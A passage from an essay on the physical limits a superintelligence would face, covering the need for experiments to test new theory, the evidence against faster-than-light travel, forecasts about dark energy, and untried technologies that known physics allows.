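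Naam's more useful idea is that technology grows quickly until it reaches the edge of current theory, then stalls until there is a better one. A superintelligence might find that theory sooner, but it couldn't do so by thought alone. AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis without a laboratory, but testing a new theory of gravity or matter would probably require energies or distances that present instruments can't reach. CERN's current collider took about ten years to build. Discoveries of this kind are also hard to use. The Higgs boson, which physicists found at CERN in 2012, lasts about 10⁻²² seconds.

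We have seen no sign of travellers from other galaxies, which adds to the experimental evidence against faster-than-light travel. Without a speed limit, they could have reached us from any of the hundreds of billions of galaxies in the observable universe. That is about a thousand times as many galaxies as they could have come from at 99% of light speed in the past five billion years. This evidence is weak if intelligent life is extremely rare.

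A forecaster could reasonably give faster-than-light travel or signalling much less than a 1% chance of ever being possible. Unknown physics should hardly affect forecasts for the first few decades after a singularity. It deserves more weight in forecasts of events billions of years away. Cosmologists understand dark energy so poorly that a forecaster could give perhaps a 10% chance or more to a large change in the size of the reachable universe.

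Unknown methods that obey known physics deserve far more weight at every stage than ways round it. Nobody has designed a 30-gram machine that could start an industry on an asteroid, or a large reversible computer that wastes almost no energy, but no known law rules out either. The only evidence against them is that people have failed so far, which is also the main kind of evidence for the Exponential Time Hypothesis.
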